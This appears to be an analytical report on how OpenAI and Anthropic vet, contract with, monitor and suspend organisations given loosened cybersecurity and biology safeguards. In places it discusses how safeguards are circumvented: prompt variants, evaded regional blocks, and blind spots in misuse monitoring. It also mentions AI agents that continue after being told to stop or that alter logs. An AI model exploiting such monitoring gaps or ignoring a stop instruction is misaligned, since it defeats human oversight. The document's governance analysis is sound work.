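Individuals who want Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's lower approved tier, need an eligible paid plan, a physical security key and a successful identity check. OpenAI rejects anyone whose check shows that they are under 18, and it does not offer Daybreak in every region. Its support staff can't override a failed check or explain why it failed. Individual Blue users need the security key even if they belong to a company's Business workspace.

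The owner of an organisation's workspace or API account applies for Blue. After any business verification, OpenAI carries out "internal eligibility and suitability checks", which the onboarding guide does not describe. The owner has to contact an OpenAI account representative to get Red, and approval for Blue doesn't count as approval for Red.

Anthropic is more open than OpenAI about what evidence it accepts. Its list helps honest small firms decide whether to apply, but also shows dishonest ones what to fake. OpenAI avoids the second problem, but its unpublished suitability checks fit poorly with its stated wish for objective criteria. Publishing the list seems the better choice, because most items on Anthropic's are hard to forge even for someone who knows about them. Someone can invent a client reference fairly easily, but would find it harder to fake a listing in a public registry.

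### Is affiliation a better test in biology?

OpenAI's biology schemes admit only organisations. Its earlier *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was for select institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI reviewed their biosafety and security controls before granting access. In April 2026 it launched GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life-sciences model, for organisations with legitimate research and strong governance. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the approved customers. *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026) reports that by June OpenAI had opened the GPT-Rosalind preview to eligible organisations worldwide, including some without an enterprise account.

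A separate tier loosens restrictions on OpenAI's mainline models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply for the organisation. The organisation must also attest that it has misconduct policies, channels for reporting concerns, basic controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees access. The approved uses include vaccine development, public-health work, supervised science teaching and due diligence on life-science companies, so an applicant does not necessarily need a laboratory.

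Anthropic's equivalent programme is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the company said that its Claude Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug-development queries, which left researchers in biology and chemistry with the Opus models. It was working with the US government on a programme to give life-science professionals access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. The announcement included no eligibility criteria.

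There is good reason to give affiliation more weight in biology, because an affiliated biologist may work under people who understand the experiment and can stop it. Making or altering an organism takes a laboratory, and laboratories often have someone whose job is to review the work. According to the University of Vermont's *IBC Policies and Procedures*, US National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines require each institution to set up a biosafety committee with authority to approve research and teaching that involve recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA. A draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* would set requirements for federal and local oversight of research with biohazards.

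In security, affiliation mostly shows that an organisation exists and takes some care of its own computers. A bug hunter can do serious work alone on a laptop. A penetration test is legitimate because the system's owner has consented to it, and an employer can't give that consent for somebody else's system.

But the advantage is limited in biology. The draft NIH policy covers research "in laboratory settings", and someone can ask a model to help design a virus long before there is a laboratory experiment to review. Recent cases also show that affiliation doesn't settle whether research is benign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes five cases of possible biological misuse, according to McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

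In one case, a scientist asked Claude to help write a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that the application proposed making the virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The project's link to a military research institute made Anthropic more suspicious, so affiliation counted against the user. Yet Anthropic wasn't sure what the scientists intended, and The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* gives this as part of the reason the company withheld the names of the researchers and institutions.

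These cases show that a real scientist with a real grant proposal can be the kind of person a developer is worried about. We can't tell from them whether a vetting scheme would have approved these users, because they had got around Anthropic's regional blocks and disguised their research. Affiliation is probably a better test in biology than in security if the developer finds out what oversight the institution provides and whether it covers the proposed use. An institutional email address alone is weak evidence in either field.

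### Three hard cases

Independent bug hunters earn rewards by reporting flaws to companies. Anthropic treats this work as internal use as long as they follow each bounty programme's rules and aren't working for a client. But they can get only Defense Access, however good their record, so they can't use Claude to write full exploits. At OpenAI, they could apply for Blue but would need an exception to get Red.

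This seems a poor use of the evidence. A long public record of reporting flaws is about the best sign of good conduct that anyone in security can offer, and it belongs to the hunter personally. The hunter could try to avoid the restriction by forming a company. Anthropic's rule for established firms sets no minimum age or headcount, so a one-person company with a recent CVE credit in its own name appears to meet it. The company would also need to attest to the security controls, and Anthropic might still refuse. If Anthropic approved, the hunter's permissions would change even though Anthropic had learned little new about the hunter. A better rule might let individuals with strong records write exploits for targets in public bounty programmes, where the owner has already published what testers may do.

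If a two-person testing firm abroad has no CVE credit or accreditation, both partners need certifications, and the firm stops meeting the small-firm rule if either leaves. The partners must also attest to background checks, presumably on each other. Even then, Anthropic's approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. To test clients' systems, the firm has to apply again for approval as a managed service and name a security contact and a company officer who signs off, who may be the same person in a firm this size.

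OpenAI may be of even less use to these testing firms. Even if Daybreak is available in their region, its onboarding guide allows its use only for internal work and rules out "externally offered security services", which are most of what a testing firm sells. The guide also allows work on systems that an organisation has explicit authority to assess, which could include a client's systems, so a careful firm would ask OpenAI before using Daybreak for a client.

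The firm's location is harder to deal with than its size. If a government can force the partners to hand over their login, their honesty offers limited protection. Refusing the firm on those grounds could be reasonable even though the partners have done nothing wrong. If the model is hosted, the developer has milder options than refusal. The developer could approve the firm for Defense Access first, monitor the account, and close it if control seems to have passed to someone else. Closing the account would not recover any exploit the firm had already produced, so the developer has a reason to be slower to grant Red Team Access than access for malware analysis.

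The third case is a university laboratory whose users include students. In biology, OpenAI's terms allow "institutionally supervised scientific education". A class that works with recombinant DNA may already need approval from a biosafety committee, and the university can link students' access to that class. Anthropic's discounted plan for scientists verifies the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a laboratory, who can then add the other researchers. The plan does not unlock restricted biology, but a restricted tier could add users in the same way. The investigator would need to remove students as they leave, and might not know each of them well.

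The same university could apply to Anthropic for Defense Access in security. Anthropic would verify the university and the person applying, but by default it doesn't limit how many users the university can then add. On a Team plan, every user gets access automatically. A lecturer could therefore give a large class looser safeguards without any student showing Anthropic an ID, although a student who applied alone would have to show one. Similarly, OpenAI rejects individual applicants under 18, but its onboarding guide for organisations sets no age limit.

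Red Team Access is a poor fit for teaching. The university could add only members of the testing team named in its application, up to 75 people, and would have to attest to background checks. For a course on penetration testing, it would make more sense to approve the course itself, restrict students to practice systems the university owns, and end their access when the term ends.

### Licensing the person or the organisation

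As the student case shows, the main weakness of licensing organisations is that the developer may know very little about the person using the model. But an organisation can supervise and discipline its staff, and the developer has far fewer applications to read. An organisation can also carry on when an employee leaves, while an individual licence depends entirely on one person's judgement and account.

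Licensing the person has a different advantage, because people keep their skills and record of conduct when they change employers. A tester with ten years of careful disclosure is no less trustworthy after leaving a large firm, but under the current rules may lose the ability to use Claude for exploit writing on the day they resign. Past misuse could also go unnoticed, because Anthropic asks in-house and government teams for a lead and an approximate headcount but doesn't list the names of all members among the required evidence. If an employer quietly dismissed someone for misusing the model, the next employer could add that person to its own team without either company telling the developer.

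Anthropic's upper tiers partly combine the two approaches. The organisation holds the licence but can share it only with the team it described, and some applicants have to prove the skills of individual testers. A fuller version would register every user by name and keep the record when they changed jobs. This would cost money, intrude on privacy and require a way to correct mistakes, so it would be excessive for malware analysis. It is easier to justify for Specialized Access, where Anthropic allows each organisation at most 25 users and already reviews every applicant in depth.

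## How the tiers are written into terms of service

Almost everything that separates one tier from another is a contract term, including Anthropic's limit of 25 users on Specialized Access. The terms are spread across several documents. A customer opening an account accepts general terms, which incorporate a usage policy that applies to everyone. To join a trusted access programme, the customer accepts further terms, and a firm that wants to use its access for clients also accepts an addendum.

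### Which document prevails

Anthropic applies its consumer terms to the Free, Pro and Max plans and its commercial terms to the API and the Team and Enterprise plans. Its *Service Specific Terms* supplement the commercial terms and prevail over them in a conflict. Section G provides for trusted access programmes, through which Anthropic can offer capabilities "available only to program participants", who must accept any extra terms before they get access. Under the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), supplemental terms for a service also prevail over the general ones.

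The order of precedence matters because the documents contradict each other. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces the August 2025 edition of Anthropic's commercial terms for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud. Those terms let a business use Claude "to power products and services" for its own customers, which the verification programme forbids unless Anthropic approves the product. If the general terms prevailed, a security firm could argue that it already had permission to build a scanner on its less restricted access. Section G requires applicants to accept the programme terms in order to join, but it doesn't say whether those terms override the commercial terms. A court or arbitrator would probably follow the more specific document.

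OpenAI ranks its documents more explicitly. The May 2025 edition of its Services Agreement puts the customer's order form first, followed by the service-specific terms, the agreement itself and the company's policies. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, still prevail over the main agreement. They have sections on synthetic voices, medical use and financial plugins, but none on Daybreak. OpenAI publishes the Daybreak rules in a help-centre article, which is not one of the four ranked documents. The company also requires approved users to agree to a Cyber Abuse Policy.

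The Services Agreement also lets customers build products on OpenAI's API, so OpenAI's ban on customer-facing use of Daybreak seems to have a weaker contractual basis than Anthropic's, unless an order form or the terms of approval repeat the ban. OpenAI can still turn off access, so the weakness would matter mainly if a customer brought a claim.

Giving the order form precedence favours customers large enough to negotiate one. Under the May 2025 edition, most later updates did not apply to an order form both parties had signed, but updated terms for a new service applied as soon as the customer used it. A bank with a signed form could therefore keep its old terms for an existing model and still have to accept new ones for a model like GPT-6 Cyber.

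The table compares the general terms behind these programmes.

| | Anthropic consumer terms (October 2025) | Anthropic commercial terms (August 2025, Amazon edition) | OpenAI Services Agreement (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for suspension | Suspected breach or a legal duty; Anthropic also reserves a general right to suspend the service | Reasonable belief that the customer broke the rules, a risk to the service, legal or cost reasons, or loss of a supplier | Breach, a legal duty, or a security emergency |
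| Notice of suspension | None required | Reasonable efforts to give written notice | Reasonable efforts, unless OpenAI needs to act first |
| Changes to the terms | At Anthropic's discretion; continued use counts as acceptance | Usually 30 days after posting | At least 30 days' notice if OpenAI judges the effect material, with an exception for legal changes |
| Disputes | Courts in San Francisco | Arbitration | Arbitration, with some exceptions |
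| General cap on the developer's liability | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

OpenAI has since updated its business terms, and the current version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that monitors companies' terms. Its automated summary describes the same 12-month cap, mandatory arbitration and similar grounds for suspension. ConductAtlas also describes arbitration and a right to suspend access without liability in Anthropic's terms for direct business customers. OpenAI's consumer terms differ from Anthropic's on disputes, requiring individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of creating an account (ConductAtlas, 2026).

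Two independent researchers with the same operator licence can therefore have different rights. A researcher who holds Defense Access through a Pro plan can take Anthropic to court but might recover only $100, while one who holds it through the API has to go to arbitration and can recover at most 12 months' fees. The programme terms could change this, but an applicant who picks a plan for its price probably won't realise that the choice also affects their rights.

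### The clauses that create a tier

In practice, an operator licence belongs to an account. Anthropic treats a company's Claude account and its developer Console account as separate organisations, and approval for one doesn't cover the other. Within the Console, an administrator assigns the tier to particular workspaces. Every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25 seats. If the customer exceeds it, all its workspaces lose access to the programme until it removes someone.

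A company that holds an account can also be sold. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from transferring the agreement without written consent. OpenAI's May 2025 terms let a customer transfer the agreement, with 30 days' notice, to a buyer of substantially all of its business. Those terms predate Daybreak, and it would be odd if OpenAI's approval passed automatically to a buyer it had never vetted. A buyer of the company's shares may not need a transfer, because the customer is still the same company.

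The terms also specify a permitted purpose. OpenAI allows "authorized defensive cybersecurity work", which includes simulated attacks as well as patching. Its Cyber Abuse Policy narrows this by forbidding dual-use work done with malicious intent, without proper authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given. Anthropic defines the purpose through its tiers and the applicant's own description, but its usage policy still applies in full, so a customer can break the contract with a request that the loosened filters let through. ConductAtlas reports that Anthropic's usage policy now mentions the verification programme and allows the company to warn users or limit their access as well as suspend them.

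OpenAI lets customers test only systems that they "own, operate, or are explicitly authorized to test or analyze". Daybreak approval does not give them that authorisation. OpenAI's article doesn't specify what proof of the owner's permission a tester must keep. The confirmation Anthropic asks of some teams is a general promise made when they apply, so Anthropic doesn't get a copy of each permission.

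Most approved customers may use their access only internally. OpenAI forbids "resale, proxying, embedding, or downstream access" for outsiders. Proxying means passing someone else's requests through the approved account, and embedding means building the model into a product. Anthropic's commercial terms also forbid resale without approval. Without these clauses, one approved firm could supply many unapproved ones, which would defeat the purpose of vetting.

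Attestations make an organisation's security promises part of the agreement. For Red Team Access, an organisation attests that it uses phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic, among other controls. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices. A false attestation gives Anthropic grounds for complaint even if nobody has misused the model. The requirements can also become stricter during the licence. From 15 December 2026, customers with Defense Access must use phishing-resistant login and may no longer use long-lived API keys.

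Section G lets Anthropic suspend, change or end a programme, or one customer's access to it, even if the customer has not violated a policy. The programme terms determine what notice, if any, the customer gets. The commercial terms separately require 30 days' notice if Anthropic ends the whole agreement without a breach. This requirement probably gives little protection to an operator that loses its tier but keeps its contract, because Section G prevails in a conflict. OpenAI's agreement lets a customer leave if an update materially reduces what the services can do, provided the customer acts within five business days of being notified. The agreement doesn't specify whether losing a tier counts as such an update.

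Developers sometimes protect existing customers from changes. When Anthropic introduced its three tiers in October, it let members keep using the models they already had under their existing terms, and moved them to a new tier only for the newer models. This was sensible, because a firm may have relied on its approval when promising clients months of work. But Anthropic chose to do this, and Section G would have allowed it to treat existing members more harshly.

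### Serving clients and building products

When an approved organisation applies to serve clients, Anthropic sorts the offering by who controls the model and what the client receives.

An approved security firm might check a retailer's code for flaws as a managed service. Its staff run Claude on the code, read the findings and send the retailer a finished report or a patch. To get approval, the firm describes how the service works and accepts the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

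If the firm gives the retailer a "scan" button instead, the service becomes a product, even though the retailer can't type anything. It is a constrained product if the software decides what to ask Claude and turns the answer into, say, a ranked list of flaws. Anthropic refused full applications for constrained products in early October. It now accepts them, but only for Defense Access and only if the firm lets Anthropic retain data. A penetration-testing firm can therefore apply to sell its staff's work with Claude, but it can't yet sell an automated tool that uses Red Team Access.

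If the firm adds a chat box for the retailer's follow-up questions, it has an *unconstrained product*, because the client can now direct the model. A product that shows Claude's answer word for word is also unconstrained. Anthropic doesn't yet approve this category, which is the riskiest because an unvetted client would have much of an approved operator's access, though the firm might still limit which requests it passed on.

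The firm also has to keep its client work separate. On the Console, it can run internal work with loosened safeguards in one workspace and ordinary customer traffic in another. A Team plan can't be divided this way, so Anthropic tells Team customers not to serve anyone from that account until Anthropic has approved the service. It treats unapproved client use as grounds for removal from the programme.

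OpenAI allows client use of Daybreak only through its partner programme. It offers partners two arrangements that closely resemble Anthropic's first two categories. In a product integration, the partner builds approved capabilities into a limited workflow with curated outputs. In a managed service, trained partner staff remain "hands-on-keyboard" and the client gets the result.

Would-be partners submit a form, and OpenAI contacts those whose plans fit, but it does not promise a decision by any date. The selected firms build and test their services with OpenAI's engineers before launch. Partners can get Blue or Red depending on the work, and their services can include penetration testing and red teaming, according to an OpenAI announcement carried by Pipeline. This process gives OpenAI more say over each service, but a small firm probably has a better chance with Anthropic's published form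 than with a programme whose partners include Accenture and IBM.

Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, which covers its general partner network, incorporates a programme guide, Anthropic's policies and any terms for a specific programme. A consultancy that belongs to the network and also sells a managed security service would need to read all of these alongside its commercial terms and the cyber addendum.

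### An illustrative operator licence

These clauses are an illustration. Neither company uses this text, although most of the clauses have a counterpart in the real terms.

- *Holder.* This licence belongs to the company named above and covers only the staff and accounts it has listed. If someone else takes control of the company, the licence pauses until the developer has reviewed the new owner.
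- *Purpose.* The holder may use the restricted capabilities only for the security work described in its application.
- *Targets.* Before each test, the holder must get written permission from someone with authority over the system. The permission must name the system, the methods and the dates.
- *Clients.* The holder's staff may work for clients if the developer has approved the service. Clients may receive reports and patches that those staff have reviewed. They may not instruct the model or see its raw output.
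- *No passing on.* The holder may not sell, lend or share its access.
- *Security.* The holder confirms that its answers about security are true. It must tell the developer within a day if an answer stops being true or if it suspects that someone has stolen a login.
- *Warnings.* The holder may always warn people who are at risk from a flaw it finds.
- *Suspension.* The developer may suspend access at once if it reasonably suspects a breach or serious harm. It must give reasons within two working days. If the holder objects, someone who did not make the decision must review it within ten working days.
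- *Changes.* The developer must give 30 days' notice before it narrows the licence, unless it needs to act sooner to prevent serious harm.
- *Conflicts.* This licence prevails over the general terms, but it does not permit anything that the usage policy forbids.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital hires a consultant with a one-person company to test its appointment-booking website. The consultant is so far within the licence, because the model's developer has approved the consultant's service and the hospital's head of IT has signed a letter that names the site, the methods and a week in March.

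The booking site sends patients to another company's page to pay, and the hospital can't authorise an attack on that company. If the consultant lets the model follow the link and probe the payment page, the consultant breaks the targets clause, even if the hospital's letter is genuine. That is the right result, but the consultant still has to set up the model to stop at the link.

The consultant might also want to run the model on a hospital laptop, because the laptop is already on the network. Hospital staff could then read the raw output or type their own instructions, which the clients clause forbids. The consultant should instead connect a company laptop to the network. Anthropic's requirement that Red Team customers use devices they control also rules out the hospital laptop.

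The draft does worse when the hospital reasonably asks for a copy of the exploit so that its programmers can check their repair. The clients clause mentions only reports and patches, but adding exploits to the list would go too far. An exploit for booking software that the hospital wrote itself threatens nobody else, but if 400 hospitals use the same software, it could be used against the other 399. A better clause would let the consultant hand over a reviewed exploit for software that only the client uses, and otherwise provide a test that detects the flaw without exploiting it. Anthropic's phrase "finished deliverables reviewed by your staff" also leaves open whether clients can receive exploits.

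Suppose the developer suspends the account on Wednesday because of an automatic flag. The consultant gets the reasons on Friday, just as the permitted week ends, and a successful review comes too late for the consultant to finish the test. A faster review would help, but developers are unlikely to guarantee every small customer an answer within hours. The consultant's contract with the hospital should allow the test to be finished by hand or at a later date.

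Under the actual rules, the consultant would need both Red Team Access and managed-service approval from Anthropic. The partner programme is the safer option at OpenAI.

### What a contract cannot do

A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so the developer can't enforce a tester's licence against a thief who uses the tester's stolen login or someone who finds a leaked exploit. The developer can still close the account or rely on computer-crime law.

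The people the rules are meant to protect are usually not parties to the contract either. If the consultant damages the payment company's system, that company can't demand that OpenAI enforce its rules on authorisation, because OpenAI's Services Agreement gives third parties no right to sue under it. The payment company might have another legal claim against the consultant, but not under the operator licence.

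Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early programme for Mythos, shows how these private terms can affect outsiders. Its confidentiality rules initially restricted what participants could share about their findings. A small company running the same vulnerable software had no say in those rules and no contractual right to a warning. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 Anthropic began allowing users to pass information about threats to others who might have similar flaws. Quartz (2026) describes pressure from lawmakers and others who feared that the restrictions would hurt smaller organisations. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Anthropic said it had adapted the terms as the programme matured.

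A contract also can't create a crime or a public fine. If an operator breaks the licence, the developer can suspend access, seek damages or ask a court to order the operator to stop. Anthropic also reserves the right in its consumer terms to report users to law enforcement, but prosecutors would need to show that the conduct broke a law. A firm that used Red Team Access for an undeclared but lawful purpose might lose its account and face no public penalty.

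Damages are also a limited deterrent. The liability cap in Anthropic's commercial terms applies to both parties, so a small firm that paid $3,000 over the past year would generally owe Anthropic no more than $3,000 for Anthropic's own losses. The cap doesn't apply to the firm's duty to cover claims that outsiders bring against Anthropic because the firm broke the usage policy. Those claims could be very large, but a two-person company may not have the money to cover them.

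A contract also doesn't guarantee a fair hearing. A developer can promise one, as in the illustrative suspension clause, but it can also leave the clause out or remove it later. Anthropic has an appeals process for suspended consumer accounts, but runs it itself. Under the 2025 editions, business customers can go to an arbitrator after up to 45 days of informal talks with Anthropic or 60 days with OpenAI. The arbitrator can decide whether the developer broke the agreement. If the agreement gives the developer wide discretion to end access, the operator may have little basis for a claim, even if the decision was a mistake.

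Consumer law can limit some one-sided terms. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a consumer isn't bound by a term they had no chance to negotiate if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at their expense. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless there are serious grounds, or change a contract without a valid reason stated in it. Suspected misuse of an exploit-writing tool would often count as serious grounds, but a general right to end access at any time without notice looks easier to challenge.

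Anthropic acknowledges in its consumer terms that some of its liability limits may not apply everywhere, and it gives subscribers in Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Taiwan seven days to cancel. In a separate version of the terms, the other party is Anthropic's Irish company. But the EU directive protects people who act outside their trade or profession, and most qualified operators are security professionals doing their jobs. A volunteer who maintains open-source software in the evenings might qualify as a consumer, while a full-time bug hunter on the same Pro plan probably would not. Even for the volunteer, the law would usually only strike out the unfair term, and it wouldn't oblige Anthropic to approve anyone for a tier.

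## How access is checked and withdrawn

A developer can enforce an operator licence only if it knows who is using the account and can cut them off. Suppose a payments company with a six-person testing team wants Claude to write exploits against the company's own systems. It needs Red Team Access, so it will go through most of Anthropic's checks.

### From application to decision

A company administrator signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal and submits a single application for the whole organisation. The administrator cannot edit or cancel the application after submitting it. Anthropic verifies the business and reviews the evidence about the team. If the company already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits for a decision on the higher one.

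| Tier | Target for a decision | Approved users | Login and API keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Two days | No default limit | Multi-factor login; API keys that expire within seven days. From 15 December 2026, phishing-resistant login and no long-lived keys |
| Red Team Access | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand | Up to 75 | Phishing-resistant login; API keys turned off in the Console |
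| Specialized Access | No target; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government | Up to 25 | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on |

An API key is a password for software, and anyone who copies one can use it until it expires or somebody cancels it. Anthropic recommends that customers replace their keys with temporary credentials, which their software receives after proving its identity. Phishing-resistant login uses a method, such as a physical security key, that won't work on a fake login page. The December change therefore brings the lowest tier's login rules close to those of the other two.

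Decisions can come much faster than the targets. In September Sebastian van de Meer's *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a post on a German technology blog, described a blocked request, an application and an approval on the same day. Cankurt's approval took under four hours. But both applicants used the older programme, which had only one level of access, and people whose applications fail may be less likely to write about them. The payments company should expect to wait more than two weeks.

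A company seeking access from OpenAI would fill in an intake form and go through the business and suitability checks. OpenAI then tells the company which tiers, models and products it may use. OpenAI's onboarding guide gives no target for how long this takes.

### What small error rates add up to

Any review will wrongly approve some applications and wrongly decline others. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its support page that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". The example below uses invented figures to show how such mistakes add up.

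When few applicants are malicious, even a review that seems accurate can refuse mostly legitimate people. Suppose that 100,000 people apply for a tier and 1 in 1,000 of them is malicious. A review that rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the legitimate ones would let in 5 of the 100 malicious applicants. It would also refuse 4,995 of the 99,900 legitimate ones, so fewer than 2% of the people it refused would be malicious.

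| Share of applicants who are malicious | Malicious applicants rejected | Legitimate applicants rejected | Malicious applicants approved | Legitimate applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 5 | 4,995 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 20% | 1 | 19,980 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 1% | 20 | 999 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 5% | 50 | 4,950 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 5% | 0.5 on average | about 5,000 |

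The stricter review in the second row keeps out four more malicious applicants than the first but also refuses nearly 15,000 more legitimate ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on the tier. The extra refusals are probably justified if they keep four criminals from getting help attacking power grids, but might not be if the help is with analysing malware. Far fewer organisations apply for a tier like the power-grid one, so the developer can also investigate each applicant properly instead of just refusing more.

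The last two rows show why it's hard to know how strict to be. The number of legitimate applicants refused hardly changes with the share of attackers, but the number of attackers approved changes a hundredfold. A developer could estimate how many legitimate applicants it refuses by re-examining a sample of refusals. It would need to know how many attackers apply to estimate how many it approves, and those it approves have a strong incentive not to reveal themselves.

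Letting refused applicants reapply, as Anthropic does after seven days, also changes the results. If every refused applicant in the first row reapplied once, and the second review were independent of the first, only about 250 legitimate applicants would still be refused, but about 10 malicious ones would be approved in total. With up to ten attempts each, about 40 of the 100 malicious applicants would succeed. In practice the attempts aren't independent, because a developer can compare a new application with the old one and look harder at anyone whose story has changed. Developers therefore have good reason to keep records of refusals and to ask for new evidence instead of repeating the same check.

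### Turning access on

On most of Anthropic's products, approval takes effect only when an administrator assigns it. The payments company's administrator creates a separate workspace in the Console, adds the six testers and turns on the tier. The workspace stays inactive until it meets Anthropic's security requirements. The administrator can later add another member of the same team without a new application.

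At OpenAI, the customer's administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects, and testers still have to switch it on in Codex. API requests must specify the tier; otherwise, OpenAI applies standard safeguards.

This makes it harder to use the looser safeguards by accident, but it gives customers more settings to get wrong. A request can fail because it uses a key from an old project, goes through the wrong workspace or specifies the wrong tier. OpenAI suggests that new customers test their access by requesting an exploit for a published React flaw on a local machine. If the model refuses, the customer still has to work out whether the cause is a faulty setup or an intended limit.

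Account security is stricter at the higher levels. OpenAI requires organisations with Daybreak Red to use single sign-on, so a company can close a departing employee's access along with their other work accounts. By default, API customers using GPT-6 Cyber must also list the network addresses their requests will come from, so someone who stole a key would also need a way into the customer's network to use it.

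For individuals, OpenAI relies on a physical security key. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to register one or lose their access. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, and the key has to be a model whose secret can't be copied. Someone without a working key can start recovery with a saved code and wait 48 hours, but OpenAI warns that a user who loses every login method and recovery code may lose the account permanently. Support staff can't bypass the key requirement, so a thief can't talk them into doing it.

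### Why monitoring needs stored data

These rules make a stolen login less likely, but not impossible. A thief's requests would come from an approved account, where asking for an exploit is normal, so a filter that reads one request at a time is unlikely to detect the theft. Signs of it are more likely to appear across many requests, such as a sudden change in working hours or a series of targets unrelated to payments.

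Anthropic stores data to detect misuse that spans many requests, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. For example, some users send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards, and an espionage or extortion campaign may not be visible in any single request. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes the same problem at OpenAI, where requests that each look like ordinary research can together suggest an attack. Stored data also helps a developer notice when an AI agent keeps going after its user tells it to stop.

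Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had an agreement that it would store nothing. The rule also covers the Fable models, which use the same underlying models with more safeguards. Anthropic separately requires data retention for everyone in the verification programme, except organisations with an exemption.

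Automated systems scan the stored data, and by default no Anthropic employee can read it. If the systems flag something, a reviewer from a small approved group may look at it, and each viewing is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it. Flagged material can be kept for up to two years, according to CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*.

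The human reviewer matters because attackers are so rare that a developer that suspended every flagged account would mostly suspend legitimate customers. In the first row of the illustration, the developer approves 94,905 legitimate applicants and 5 malicious ones. If the automatic system flags all 5 malicious customers and only 1% of the legitimate ones, 949 of the 954 flags are wrong.

### Who holds the logs

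The payments company's prompts will contain its source code and descriptions of flaws it hasn't fixed. If a developer stores such prompts from many testing teams, attackers will very much want to read them. An opinion piece in TechRadar advises companies to find out exactly what code, logs and findings leave their systems before they connect one of these models.

Other customers have legal reasons to object. CX Today reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the retention rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many companies must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Some also have to notify all their own customers and update contracts before another company can hold their data.

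Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is Anthropic's attempt to keep monitoring customers' activity without holding their data. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automatic systems still scan a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins, but the flags can go to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. Each part is optional. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, although customers who hold the data pay their cloud provider to store and move it.

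OpenAI took a similar approach in August with Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented as a response to the same demand from businesses. The content stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The main difference is who learns about a flag. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that information to decide whether to act, and a customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the underlying content.

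Both designs should work well against a thief or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch them too and knows which activity is normal. They are weaker if the approved organisation itself is misusing the model. A front company that received the only copy of its own flags could ignore them. The signal sent to OpenAI gives some protection against this, though OpenAI's staff would have to judge the case without seeing what the customer had asked. Some signal to the developer seems essential for operator licences, at least in the tiers that allow exploit writing.

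OpenAI and Anthropic are introducing customer-held storage at different speeds. OpenAI already requires Private Safety Processing for most GPT-6 Cyber projects that have a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic planned to make its version broadly available in autumn 2026, and the verification programme's rules still describe it as forthcoming. In the meantime, under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can have zero retention on the Fable models for their own internal applications.

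Anthropic normally requires human review of flags in the verification programme, but Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support this review. Until it does, only Bedrock customers with an exemption from data retention can use the programme. Anthropic still applies its real-time filters to these customers, but not the checks that need weeks of stored activity.

### Suspension and coming back

If a reviewer at Anthropic confirms a problem with the payments company's account, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw the permission under the contract. The company should act first if it finds the stolen login itself. On OpenAI's API, a change to a project's access can take up to 15 minutes to take effect, so the company would also want to cancel the stolen key. TechRadar's contributor recommends rehearsing how to cut access before the model sees any sensitive data, and giving one person the authority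 to do so without calling a meeting. The contributor also suggests keeping the logs where the model can't alter them, so there is still a record if the model caused the damage.

An individual with Daybreak Blue can lose approval without being suspected of misuse. This can happen if they turn off a security setting, remove their only qualifying key or move to a plan that isn't eligible. Fixing the setting doesn't restore the approval. The user has to pass the identity check again and reapply, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee approval.

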